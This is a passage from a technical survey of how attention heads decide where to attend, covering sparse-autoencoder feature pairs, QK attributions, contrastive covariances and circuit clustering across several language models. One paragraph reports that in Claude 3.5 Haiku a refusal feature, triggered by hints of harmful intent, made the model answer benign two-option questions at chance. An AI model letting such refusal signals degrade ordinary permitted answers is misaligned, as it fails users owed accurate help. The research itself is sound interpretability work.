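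UNPACK's more serious limitation for explaining attention is that it treats the attention weights as fixed and divides up the raw score behind each one. It therefore gives credit to contributions that raise every token's score by the same amount. In the first section's worked example, the first writer supplied 16 of the rival token's 21 points, so UNPACK's query branch would give that writer 76% of the credit. ACC++ would give it none, because removing it would leave the attention weights unchanged. Chen and colleagues subtract the average across tokens when they measure how strongly two components communicate, but not when they pass credit backward.

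UNPACK and ACC++ suit different purposes. In the IOI circuit, UNPACK found that the duplicate-token heads contribute both to the information the S-inhibition heads move and to the keys that influence where those heads attend, with a median rank of 4 for the keys. ACC++ draws no edge for the moved information, but it can test whether the duplicate-token heads' contribution to the keys is large enough to change where the S-inhibition heads attend.

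## Splitting scores into pairs of learned features

The tracing methods in the previous section first find the components that make a head attend to a token, then look for their meaning, often with vague results. Splitting a score into pairs of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features gives terms that already have labels, such as "first name" at the destination and "title preceding name" at the source. Most of the evidence comes from close study of a few prompts or heads, so it is much better at showing why a head attended to a particular token than how often the same mechanism occurs.

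### From a dictionary to a list of terms

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a residual vector $x$ into a long list of activations, $a=\text{ReLU}(W_E x+b_E)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder multiplies each activation by that feature's direction and adds up the results, which gives an approximation $\hat x$. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i a_i .$$

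The first part of the loss penalises a poor approximation, and the second penalises activations so that most features stay at zero on any one token. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs this way on GPT-2 small in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. Each SAE had 24,576 features, or 32 for every dimension of the residual stream. Training each one took one billion tokens of text and 20 hours on an Nvidia A100.

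The approximation always leaves an error $\varepsilon$, and many SAEs also add a constant vector $\beta$ for every token. The destination and source vectors are then

$$x=\sum_i a_i f_i+\beta+\varepsilon,\qquad y=\sum_j b_j g_j+\beta'+\varepsilon',$$

and multiplying them out through the QK matrix gives

$$x^\top\Omega y=\sum_{i,j}a_i b_j\,f_i^\top\Omega g_j+\sum_j b_j\,\beta^\top\Omega g_j+\sum_i a_i\,f_i^\top\Omega\beta'+\beta^\top\Omega\beta'+E .$$

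$E$ collects the five kinds of product that contain an error vector. Liu and Deng use the same expansion without $E$.

These terms affect attention in different ways.

| Destination side | Source side | Effect on where the head attends |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Feature | favours sources with one property when the destination has another |
| Constant | Feature | favours sources with one property whatever the destination contains |
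| Feature or constant | Constant | almost none, because every source token gets nearly the same amount |
| Error on either side, or both | Anything | possibly large, but without a label |

Head 1.1 in GPT-2 small shows the second kind of effect. Ge and colleagues found that it attends to square brackets regardless of the current token, mainly because of a bias term.

The error terms can make up more of the score than the quality of the SAE suggests. Suppose a head has a single direction pair of strength 1, and each token's vector has a component of 10 along its direction in the pair, 8 from features and 2 from the error. The features account for 80% of each side, but feature pairs supply only 64 of the score's 100 points. The other 36 come from terms that involve an error on at least one side.

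### Early uses in GPT-2 small

Ge and colleagues tested the idea on a sentence in which "WebM" appears twice. GPT-2 splits the word into "Web" and "M", and at the second "Web", induction head 5.1 attends to the first "M". The largest terms in the score paired a "Web" feature at the destination with a "previous token is Web" feature at the source, which came mainly through a previous-token head in layer 2. Elhage and colleagues had derived this mechanism for toy models, and the learned features add a label to each side of it. Ge and colleagues' formula for the residual vector includes the SAE errors and the position embedding, but their formula for the score omits both, so their list of pairs doesn't add up to the whole score.

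In the IOI task, the two names can come in either order at the start of the prompt, and earlier work had treated the two versions as one task. Ge and colleagues found that the same heads took part in both versions but through completely different features, a difference that looking at whole heads had not shown. When "Mary" follows "and", the model marks it as the second of two linked entities, and the name movers use that mark to find it. When "Mary" comes first, the name movers use a different feature to find it.

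Researchers who trained SAEs on the outputs of GPT-2 small's attention layers came to a similar view in the same year. Their features marked a repeated name by whether it had first appeared before or after "and". To test this, they replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from a prompt that had different names and extra filler text. When the repeated name's first appearance stayed on the same side of "and", the model kept about 93% of its preference for the right answer, measured against a baseline of setting those outputs to zero. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept about 43%. The "position" signal that Wang and colleagues found in the S-inhibition heads' output therefore seems to depend largely on the word "and".

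The same researchers split part of the score between the final "to" and the name after "and". They followed layer 5's output as S-inhibition head 8.6 passed it to name mover 9.9. Over 100 prompts, eight feature pairs explained 62% of the variation in the individual terms, and terms with an error on either side explained about 15%. The signs of the terms changed with the order of the names. When "John" came after "and", the pairs lowered attention to that name, and when it came before "and", they raised attention to "Mary". An S-inhibition head can therefore promote the right name as well as suppress the wrong one.

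### Dictionaries built for queries and keys

An SAE on the residual stream is trained to reproduce the whole stream, including the many dimensions that a given head doesn't use. In 2024, researchers tried to avoid this waste in layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small by training two dictionaries per layer, one for queries and one for keys, with 2,400 features each. They trained the dictionaries mainly to reproduce the attention weights, so the dictionaries didn't have to capture differences among scores so low that softmax gives them weights near zero.

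A second round of training looked for the feature pairs that mattered. The researchers gave every pair in every head an adjustable multiplier $m_{ij}$, starting at 1, and computed the score as

$$\sum_{i,j} m_{ij}\,a_i\,b_j\,(q_i\cdot k_j),$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the query and key vectors of the two features. They then penalised the multipliers so that training would push as many as possible to zero without spoiling the attention weights.

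Only 14 to 20 features per dictionary were active on a typical token. Putting the reconstructed attention weights into the model recovered almost all the performance lost by removing the attention pattern altogether. That is a fairly easy baseline, because removing the pattern hurt the model less than removing some other components. Of about 69 million possible combinations of feature pair and attention head, 25,000 to 51,000 remained, or less than 0.1%.

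The last figure exaggerates the sparsity, though, because between 80% and 95% of the features in each dictionary were never active after training. At least 96% of the possible pairs therefore could not have contributed anything. Between 1% and 30% of the remaining pairs survived, which is still a large reduction at the low end, but less sparse than "one pair in a thousand".

Some of the surviving pairs are informative. On IOI prompts, name mover 10.0 and negative name mover 10.7 had the same strongest pair, whose key feature activates on names. Several query features attend to that key feature, including one for prepositions and conjunctions and another for titles that a name should follow. GPT-2 may have several name movers partly because there are several distinct situations in which to fetch a name. Another query feature, active on a large share of tokens, pairs with a key feature found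 only on the marker at the start of a text. This pair seems to direct attention to the first token by default, but a query feature that is active so often may also be standing in for the constant query bias.

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, imposed a stricter structure. In their "QK diagonalization", each query feature interacts with exactly one key feature, as singular directions do, but there can be more pairs than the head has dimensions. They could not reproduce real attention patterns well with far fewer active pairs than the head has dimensions. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more features didn't improve it. They suspect that one-to-one pairs of single directions are the wrong form, though they say their training set-up could also be at fault. The induction features were often easy to interpret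 and went beyond exact repetition, for example matching surnames or syllables in words that begin with C or K.

Jermyn and colleagues add that SAEs on attention outputs do not help explain how attention patterns form. These SAEs identify what a layer wrote, but not why it attended to the positions it did. The same is true of most replacement attention layers, which a later section covers.

### QK attributions and head loadings

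Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic developed QK attributions to fill a gap in the company's attribution graphs. An attribution graph shows the features active on one prompt and how much each contributed to the others. To keep these contributions linear, the graphs treat attention weights as fixed numbers. A graph might therefore show that a "Sally" feature on an earlier token led the model to predict "Sally", but not which heads carried the information or why they attended to that token.

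Kamath and colleagues add two things to each edge of the graph. The QK attributions are the terms of the expansion above, errors included, in order of size. The head loadings show how much each head contributed to the edge, so that a researcher knows which heads' scores to expand. Suppose a source feature with direction $f_s$ and activation $a_s$ feeds a target feature with direction $f_t$ and activation $a_t$ at a later token. The loading of head $h$ is

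$$a_s\,a_t\,w_h\;f_s^\top A_h f_t ,$$

where $w_h$ is the attention weight between the two tokens and $A_h=W_V W_O$ is the head's output-value matrix. A head has a large loading only if it attends to the source token and also converts the source feature into something like the target feature.

The formula works only if the two features are one layer apart. Between more distant features, information can pass through several heads in sequence. In a model with 12 heads per layer, each layer offers 13 routes (through any one head, or past all of them), so features five layers apart have $13^5$, or about 371,000, possible paths through attention alone. Kamath and colleagues avoid this growth in paths by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer. Each path must then pass through a feature after every layer, so no edge can involve a chain of heads.

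Kamath and colleagues tried two alternatives, SAEs on attention outputs and a replacement for the attention layers, but in both the errors built up from layer to layer until they dominated the graph. The method they chose uses gradients because edges that pass through an MLP are no longer linear, and these gradients describe only the effect of small changes around one prompt.

### Induction in Claude 3.5 Haiku

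The case studies use Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. In the simplest, the prompt is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". As the first section described, heads first copy "Aunt" onto the position of "Sally". Heads then have to copy "Sally" onto the position of the second "Aunt".

A small set of heads does this, and their scores combine a preference for names in general with a preference for names of aunts and uncles. To test the second preference, Kamath and colleagues scaled the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" only when calculating scores in the heads with high loadings, so any effect had to come through attention. When they removed the features this way, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names.

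They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to get this effect. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, intervening on fewer than half as many heads was enough. Later heads apparently compensate when earlier ones stop attending, so an explanation of one head's score can be correct even if changing that head alone doesn't change the answer.

If the aunt is called Mary Sue and the prompt ends with "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". Two interactions now stand out. A "Mary" feature at the destination matches a "token after Mary" feature at the source, and a "name of aunt or uncle" feature matches its counterpart there. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", are weak.

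If the cross terms are weak, a single pair of singular directions cannot be responsible. Suppose one pair, with strength 1, produced all four terms. If the two destination features had components $p_1$ and $p_2$ along it and the two source features had components $r_1$ and $r_2$, the matching terms would be $p_1r_1$ and $p_2r_2$, and the cross terms would be $p_1r_2$ and $p_2r_1$. The product of the matching terms and the product of the cross terms both equal $p_1p_2r_1r_2$, so if the matching terms were 10 each, the cross terms would also multiply to 100 and could not both be small. At least two direction pairs must therefore be involved, and Kamath and colleagues call even this picture a dramatic oversimplification. They saw several other interactions, including one between the constant on the query side and general name features on the key side.

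### Opposites and multiple choice

When a French prompt asks for the opposite of "petit" (small), the model answers "grand" (large). Anthropic's earlier graph showed "small" features leading to "large" features, and the researchers had guessed that some heads reverse meanings. The head loadings confirmed that a limited set of heads carried the edges between these features. Inhibiting "opposite" features on the query side made the model predict other French words for "small", such as "faible". Inhibiting "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but weaker effect. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gives a similar account of an opposites task in another model, where features for "large" and "opposite" at the source helped draw the attention of the head that moved the information.

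Multiple-choice questions show more clearly why attention needs an explanation, because the model's main task is to choose which option to attend to. Asked when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A to C, the model answers "B". Kamath and colleagues found that the relevant heads matched a query feature for needing to give a multiple-choice answer with a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B. The constant on the query side also interacted with "correct answer", so these heads tend to attend to correct answers even when no question requires one. They tested the mechanism by suppressing the "correct answer" feature on B and adding it to A or C. They could not trace how the model decides that 1945 is correct, because error terms obscured the inputs from other tokens.

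In a follow-up in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-option questions. When a sentence before the question suggested that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. The "correct answer" feature was still stronger on the right option in 93% of cases, so the model could still usually tell which option was right, but the answer-selecting heads no longer reliably attended to that option.

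The cause was a negative interaction between key features for harmful content and a query feature that activates when the model refuses a request and offers an alternative. This interaction lowers the attention score, and in a typical answer-selecting head it was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random feature pairs. The refusal feature had almost no interaction with "correct answer". Suppressing the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%, and so did suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads.

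For this to work, the harm features must lower the two options' scores by different amounts, since softmax would cancel an equal reduction. In another test that fits this account, strengthening a harm feature on the wrong option restored accuracy to 81%, presumably because it lowered that option's score too. But weakening the same feature on the right option did not consistently help. The researchers suggest that the model may spread its assessment of harm over many features and layers, and they found error terms that interacted with the refusal feature in ways they couldn't explain.

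### Heads that check whether things match

Kamath and colleagues also asked the model whether the colour of a banana is yellow. It answers "Yes", but changes to "No" when "yellow" is replaced with "red". They expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but did not find clear evidence of this.

Instead, two groups of heads compare the colour with the banana directly. In the concordance heads, "yellow" features at the destination paired with "banana" features at the source raise the score, while "red" paired with "banana" lowers it. The discordance heads reverse these effects. Whichever group attends to "banana" then writes a feature that leads to the answer, either "plausible properties of things" (concordance) or "discordant statements" (discordance).

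In the main test, Kamath and colleagues took the prompt about a yellow banana, suppressed one "yellow" feature and added one "red" feature, only in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head could also flip the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads took a stronger intervention than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. They tentatively suggest that this is because many things have to be right for a statement to be correct, but one clear mismatch is enough to reject it.

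The same heads also seem to distinguish correct sums from incorrect ones. In "18+5=23", a feature for numbers at intervals of 5 interacts with "5" the way "yellow" does with "banana", and replacing the 5 with a 6 reverses the signs of the interactions. Again, there was no clear evidence that the model first calculated the answer.

Some evidence for this finding doesn't depend on the dictionary. The eigenvalues of the QK matrix skew positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that it doesn't turn. The sum of the eigenvalues is the trace, which Pan and colleagues used to measure whether a vision head prefers similar patches. The weights alone therefore suggest that one group of heads attends to matches and the other to mismatches, but they don't show that the things being matched are bananas and colours.

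### How many pairs matter

The case studies report the largest interactions but not how much of each score these cover. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) is relevant to this question, mostly through an example. A crosscoder is an SAE variant that uses one set of features to reconstruct several layers. The paper uses a crosscoder with 1,536 features for a four-layer, 33-million-parameter model that generates simple children's stories.

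The study first subtracts the average residual vector at each position in the text and trains the crosscoder on what remains. Every score then splits into four parts:

- The average query with the average key gives the head's general preference by position, for example for the last few tokens.
- The average query with the specific key shows which tokens the head favours regardless of the destination.
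- The specific query with the average key adds nearly the same amount to every source, so it mostly disappears in softmax.
- The specific query with the specific key contains the interactions between features.

The study plots the interaction strengths between the features active at two positions in one text, adjusted for how active each feature usually is. One pair interacts much more strongly than any other. The study describes such interactions as "quite sparse". This is encouraging, but the study doesn't measure how often a single pair dominates or whether a few pairs would reproduce the attention weights.

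Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) measured something like this in GPT-2 small in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. They trained an SAE on the output of every head and tried to predict when each output feature would be active from pairs of input features. A typical rule, called a skip-gram, is that "If" followed later by "then" activates a certain feature. The rule needs a query feature and a key feature that together raise the attention score, and the key feature must also promote the output feature when the head attends to the key's token.

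About 100 such rules described most output features well. Later layers needed more rules, and the predictions were still worse. The test was also fairly easy, because the rules only had to separate the 100 texts that activate a feature most strongly from 100 random texts on which it is inactive, with no borderline cases. Even so, 100 pairs for one output feature is far more than the one or two that the case studies highlight. The figures are compatible because different pairs can matter in different texts, as can different singular directions.

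Friedman and colleagues point out that their rules treat each pair as sufficient by itself, while the score is a sum over all the active pairs. In their example, the pair "If" and "then" might raise the score while the position features of the two tokens lower it at long distances. No single pair would predict whether the head attends in that case. They leave such cases for future work, so nobody knows how much of the poor performance in later layers comes from inadequate SAEs and how much from scores that depend on a balance of many pairs.

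Friedman and colleagues also found rules that depend on competition between tokens. One output feature is active at the end of web addresses, after "://" and "com". But if "twitter" appears in the text, it draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. More than a quarter of the output features in the first layer have at least one such distractor. When they inserted distractors at the start of texts, the output features became less active with each extra copy. A few other features count repeated tokens, such as one that grows stronger the more often "games" has appeared. A list of examples that activate a feature would be unlikely to reveal either kind of rule, since it doesn't show which tokens had to be absent.

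### The same heads on ordinary text

A head that picks the right answer in a quiz may do something else most of the time. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined several heads from Claude 3.5 Haiku on a broad sample of text, using an interactive tool that computes QK attributions for any pair of tokens.

Some heads perform a broader version of a familiar function. For example, one induction head matches rhymes. At the end of a line that finishes with "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream", because a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line interacts with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies like any other induction head, so its flexibility comes entirely from its attention scores.

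Other heads have several unrelated functions. One head, which earlier work had studied for its role in measuring line width, also links the two tokens of a year ("1" and "776") and the parts of long words. The attributions for years paired a "1" feature with a feature for the following three digits, which suggested that the head would respond to every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tested each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, so the attributions were correct for individual examples but suggested the wrong general rule.

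The answer-selecting head was harder to characterise. None of the texts that activate it most contained a multiple-choice question. It seems to find whatever the text has marked as relevant, such as the label in a sentiment classification or the next speaker in a dialogue, and the features involved differ completely from one case to the next. These features are nearly at right angles in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together, so the head responds to them in almost the same way. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has one general function, but haven't been able to state it precisely enough to test.

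They had more success with a head that attends to the odd one out. In 98% of 185 sentences that list five cities as belonging to a country when one does not, the country's name attended most to the foreign city. The weights explain why. A country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions in the residual stream (average cosine similarity 0.17), but the country's query and the cities' keys point in opposing directions (−0.47). For cities elsewhere, the similarity is close to zero.

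On ordinary text, this pattern was difficult to see from the words alone. In one example, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an apparently irrelevant "a". The attributions showed that the "a" carried a Zambian feature, which an earlier head had copied there from the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, while the other 51 African countries the researchers tried gave a median attention of 0.27.

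### What the feature pairs leave out

The quality of the dictionary limits any analysis that uses it. In the 2024 work on attention outputs, inserting the SAEs into layers 1 to 6 barely affected GPT-2 small's performance on IOI, but inserting them into layers 0, 7 and 8 caused a clear drop, so the researchers couldn't trace the whole circuit. Even when a dictionary's errors are small, ranking feature pairs by size can be misleading. A head's preference for names appears as one large term if the dictionary has a single feature for names, but as many pairs that each matter on a few texts if it has a hundred features for different kinds of name. A researcher could easily mistake one of those pairs for the whole mechanism.

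A second gap is that these features do not capture position. If a text mentions several people with titles, the head that links "Sally" to "Aunt" should attend to the most recent title, but the features "first name" and "title preceding name" are the same at any distance. Kamath and colleagues set this problem aside. With rotary encoding, distance affects the score when it is calculated and is not added to the residual stream, where an SAE could find it. The crosscoder study subtracts averages to separate out a head's general preference by position, but this does not show how position changes the interaction between two particular features.

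The most important gap concerns the tokens that lose. Luger and colleagues note that a head can follow a rule like "attend to A if present, otherwise B" just by scoring A higher, and that their analysis of one pair of tokens at a time cannot reveal such a rule. Franco and Crovella built the competition into the quantity they explain, and nothing in the algebra prevents the same step here. For a model without rotary encoding, and apart from normalisation, the contribution of a feature pair to relative attention is

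$$a_i\,\big(b_j-\bar b_j\big)\,f_i^\top\Omega g_j ,$$

where $\bar b_j$ is the average activation of the source feature on the other source tokens. A feature that would raise the score but is active only on a rival then gets a negative contribution. This would have made the harm features in the multiple-choice study easier to find, though an average over many irrelevant tokens can still hide a single strong competitor.

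### Features or singular directions

Singular directions avoid several of these problems. *Attend at the Right Resolution* (2026), which uses them to make attention more efficient, notes that they come straight from the pretrained weights. They therefore need no training run and leave no error term. A head in GPT-2 small always has 64 terms per score, whereas two tokens with 50 active features each have 2,500 feature pairs. Researchers also can't get different answers from having trained different dictionaries. These are strong reasons to start with singular directions when the purpose is to find which part of an upstream component's output affected a score.

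But each head has its own set of directions, and direction 14 of one head has no particular relation to direction 14 of another. A researcher therefore has to interpret every head separately and cannot follow one direction through the model. A feature, by contrast, keeps its label for every head that reads it, which is how Luger and colleagues could trace a Zambian feature from the head that wrote it to the head that responded to it.

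The number of singular directions also can't exceed the head's dimension. A head with 64 direction pairs can respond to hundreds of features, so some directions then have to serve several features at once. This may partly explain the vague descriptions of singular directions in the previous section, since a direction that combines line breaks with the first digit of a year is hard to describe briefly. But the cap also reflects a real limit of the head. When its key weights map a quiz answer and a sentiment label to nearly the same place, the head can't easily distinguish them. The singular directions show that the two are close to being a single cause for this head, although a dictionary lists them separately.

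## Comparing inputs that differ in one property

In a controlled contrast, the researcher picks a property, such as "is a fruit" or "comes second in the list", collects inputs that differ in that property and as little else as possible, and looks for the part of a head's queries and keys that differs too. The researcher therefore knows from the start what the subspace is meant to represent, whereas singular directions and learned features have to be interpreted after they are found. But if the two sets of inputs also differ in other ways, the subspace will include those differences, which makes its label less accurate.

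### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) give an early example in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* They studied Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions about academic and professional subjects. Picking the right letter was a separate skill from knowing the answer. A 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla scored 26% by letter, which is about chance, but 32% when the researchers scored the text of the options instead. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 68% by letter and 65% by text.

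In the large model, a group of "correct letter" heads attends from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right option and copies it. Lieberum and colleagues ran 1,024 prompts and collected each head's query at the final token and its keys at the four letters. They then subtracted the average query $\bar q$ and the average key $\bar k$, which gives the same kind of four-part split as in the crosscoder study:

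$$q\cdot k=\bar q\cdot\bar k+\delta_q\cdot\bar k+\bar q\cdot\delta_k+\delta_q\cdot\delta_k .$$

Only the last two terms can differ between the four letters. The third term would matter if the heads attended more to correct options regardless of the query, as the answer-selecting heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku do. In Chinchilla, only the last term carried much information about the right answer. This is probably because each letter comes before the text of its option in the prompt. A token cannot attend to later tokens, so the key at "B" cannot reflect whether the text after it is correct.

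In an SVD of the centred queries and keys, three dimensions covered roughly 65–80% of their variance. Replacing the queries and keys with their three-dimensional versions did not hurt performance on these questions. The keys formed four clusters, arranged like the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries for each correct answer pointed towards the matching cluster, though less cleanly.

Four cluster centres span at most three dimensions around their common average, so three dimensions is the expected result for any head that distinguishes four letters by four fixed keys. The more informative finding is that the heads needed almost nothing from their queries and keys beyond these three dimensions to make the choice.

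Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the subspace encodes "Nth item in a list" and tested this by changing the prompts. Changing the separators or removing the introductory sentence made no significant difference. But when random capital letters replaced A to D, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the effect on the model's loss. When the numbers 1 to 4 replaced the letters, Chinchilla itself did poorly at the task, and the heads gave almost no attention to the numbers.

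With the new labels, queries and keys mostly pointed in the same directions as with the original ones, but they lay closer to the average, so the scores differed less. The subspace therefore seems to encode partly an option's place in the list and partly something specific to the letters A, B, C and D. In the original questions, "B" was always the second option, so the effects of letter and place could not be separated.

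### Subtracting one covariance from another

Centring and SVD find the directions in which queries and keys vary most, whatever the reason. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* adds a comparison that isolates the variation due to a chosen property. The method has five steps:

1. Run the model on many prompts and collect one head's queries $q$ and keys $k$.
2. Sort the query-key pairs into matched pairs, which agree on the property, and unmatched pairs, which do not. Everything else should be the same on average in both sets.
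3. For each set, average the matrix $qk^\top$, which contains every entry of the query multiplied by every entry of the key. Call the averages $C^+$ (matched) and $C^-$ (unmatched).
4. Subtract to get $\Delta C=C^+-C^-$.
5. Take the SVD, $\Delta C=\sum_k s_k u_k v_k^\top$. The rank $r$ is the number of singular values needed to cover 99% of the sum of their squares. The first $r$ vectors $u_k$ span the property's subspace on the query side, and the first $r$ vectors $v_k$ span it on the key side.

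The subtraction works because it cancels any relation between queries and keys that is equally strong in both sets. The resulting directions depend on the prompts and lie in the head's query and key space, whereas the singular directions of $\Omega$ come from the weights alone and lie in the residual stream.

$\Delta C$ has a simple connection to the attention score. The trace of $qk^\top$ is $q\cdot k$, so

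$$\operatorname{tr}(\Delta C)=\sum_k s_k\,(u_k\cdot v_k)$$

is exactly the average score of matched pairs minus the average score of unmatched pairs. A pair of directions with a large $s_k$ therefore adds to this lead only if its query side and key side point in similar directions. If they are at right angles, the query and key vary together in a way that has no effect on the average score.

For example, suppose a head's queries and keys have two entries, one for colour and one for shape, and each property takes the value +1 or −1. The query is $(6c, s)$ and the key is $(c', s')$, so the score is $6cc'+ss'$. If shape matches in every pair, then pairs that match in colour score 7 and the others score −5. The two averages are

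$$C^+=\begin{pmatrix}6&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad C^-=\begin{pmatrix}-6&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta C=\begin{pmatrix}12&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Shape has cancelled, so $\Delta C$ has rank one. If the pairs that differ in colour also differed in shape, the lower right entry of $\Delta C$ would be 2 instead of 0. The first singular value would then account for only 97% of the sum of squares, so the method would find a two-dimensional "colour" subspace with shape as one of its dimensions.

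### A test with a known answer

The researchers first tried the method on small attention models with a task they had designed. Each item in a list carries two hidden variables and a payload, and a selector token carries the same two variables as one of the items. The model has to attend to the matching item. Because the researchers chose how many dimensions each variable has, they could check the ranks the method found.

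The method recovered the correct ranks as long as the two variables together needed no more dimensions than the head had (8 or 16). When they needed more, the model represented them in overlapping directions, and the method could not recover the correct ranks. The same problem could arise in real heads, which may well respond to more properties than they have dimensions.

The derivation also assumes that the two variables are independent and average to zero. The designers of an artificial task can guarantee this, but properties in ordinary text tend to be correlated. For instance, fruits are edible and vehicles aren't, so a "fruit" direction could partly be an "edible" direction.

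### Semantic categories

The researchers then studied Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. In both models, some heads act as filters. When a prompt lists items and asks about one category, these heads attend to the items in that category. The researchers wrote 2,000 prompts with at least five items per category and chose the three heads that most favoured the right items. For each category, they paired the query at the last token with items in the category to form matched pairs, and with all the other items to form unmatched pairs.

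For fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries, $\Delta C$ had rank one every time. The study calls this interesting, but it may largely follow from the set-up. If the final query is about the same in every prompt that asks for fruit, then

$$\Delta C\approx\bar q\,(\bar k_{\text{fruit}}-\bar k_{\text{other}})^\top,$$

which has rank one however many dimensions the head uses to represent fruit. The result shows that one direction separates the averages, not that the head has only one direction for the category.

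The arrangement of queries and keys in the space spanned by the five directions is better evidence. Both formed clusters by category, and the query clusters lined up with the key clusters. With 13 categories, the keys again formed clear clusters. Swapping the five-dimensional part of the keys between two categories moved attention from one to the other far more than swapping a random five-dimensional part did. It did not move all the attention, so the heads must also use something outside this subspace.

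### Linking an item to its box

A harder case is binding, where a model has to link an item to its partner in the text. A prompt might list nine items, each in a lettered box, followed by the question "Which box is the jam in?" Earlier work had found that models can solve this using order (the jam came second, so find the second box) or the identity of the item (find the box that goes with "jam"). Both methods usually give the same answer, so a head's attention pattern alone doesn't show which one it used.

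The researchers built 3,000 prompts and found nine heads in Llama that picked the correct box at least 30% of the time, against 11% by chance. They used a different contrast for each mechanism:

| Mechanism | Matched key | Unmatched key | How the prompts control for the other mechanism | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | the box in the same place in the list as the queried item | boxes in other places | the same item is queried every time, in shuffled positions | usually 2 or 3 |
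| Identity | the queried item's box | the box of the item that a copy of the prompt asks about | only the queried item changes between the copies | usually 9 or 10 |

Both controls can leave unwanted information in the result. If every prompt asks about jam, the matched box is always the jam's box, so a direction specific to jam could remain after the subtraction. The researchers guarded against this by testing the order subspace on items they had not queried while building it. In the identity contrast, the two boxes are also at different positions in the list, so the result may include some information about order.

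Changing the keys within either subspace moved some attention to a different box, and changing them within both moved most of it. Changing them within random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. These heads therefore seem to combine the two mechanisms, which would be hard to discover from prompts where both mechanisms point to the same box.

To see how much of a score the two subspaces explain, the researchers split the query. They first take the part in the order subspace, then the part of what remains that lies in the identity subspace, and finally whatever is left over:

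$$q\cdot k=q_{\text{order}}\cdot k+q_{\text{identity}}\cdot k+q_{\text{rest}}\cdot k .$$

The split is exact, but the first two shares depend on which step comes first, because any overlap between the subspaces counts towards the share for order.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* illustrates the split on a single text. The identity part contributed more than the order part, perhaps only because its subspace has more dimensions. The order part somewhat raised the score of one wrong box, and the identity part did the same for another. These errors are easy to miss after softmax. The two parts left a visible share of the scores unexplained. Some of it may be equal for every token and so not affect the attention pattern, but the rest must come from properties that the researchers did not vary.

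The main limitation of the method, which the study acknowledges, is that researchers have to know what to look for. They can infer from a large remainder that something is missing, but not what it is. Lieberum and colleagues had already noted this limitation in their work on Chinchilla, where they could measure only the effects of features they were able to vary.

### Letting the circuits sort themselves

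Another approach is to trace many prompts separately and see which circuits are similar. Franco and colleagues did this with ACC++, which finds the signals a head's attention depends on in a single prompt. They wrote 3,000 IOI prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. The indirect object comes first in one order ("Mary and John … John gave"), and the repeated name comes first in the other ("John and Mary … John gave"). They traced each prompt the model answered correctly.

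They described each circuit as a set of pairs, each consisting of an edge and the singular direction it runs along. In GPT-2 small, there are 658,944 possible pairs. The distance between circuits $A$ and $B$ is the Jaccard distance,

$$d(A,B)=1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},$$

so two circuits with 150 pairs each, 100 of them shared, are 0.5 apart. A standard clustering procedure then groups the circuits without using the wording or the name order.

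In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clean clusters, one for each name order, with no clear grouping by wording. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller clusters that followed the wording. The clusters were generally clearer when the comparison included singular directions than when it used only components or edges, so a list of the heads involved would have missed some of the difference.

A model can use similar methods to solve the task for prompts in separate clusters. Franco and colleagues compared Pythia's circuits for two wordings, "were working at the store" and "were commuting to the station", and found them highly similar. One difference was that head 4.5 also attended from the second "to" to itself in the "commuting" prompt. That prompt contains "to" twice, and the extra step may simply help the model tell the two apart.

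The difference in GPT-2 small seems to matter more. For each name order, Franco and colleagues took the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others in its cluster, added up the signals entering each head, and compared the totals by cosine similarity. Many heads received nearly the same signals in both circuits, but for name mover 9.9 the similarity was negative at the destination and near zero at the source.

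When the indirect object comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as the second item in a parallel pair. Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to", and head 9.9 then attends from "to" to "Kelly". When the indirect object comes first, the second-item signal is unavailable, and 9.9 relies on signals with vaguer descriptions, such as "structural or sequence-completing token". In both cases, a signal for proper nouns also helps.

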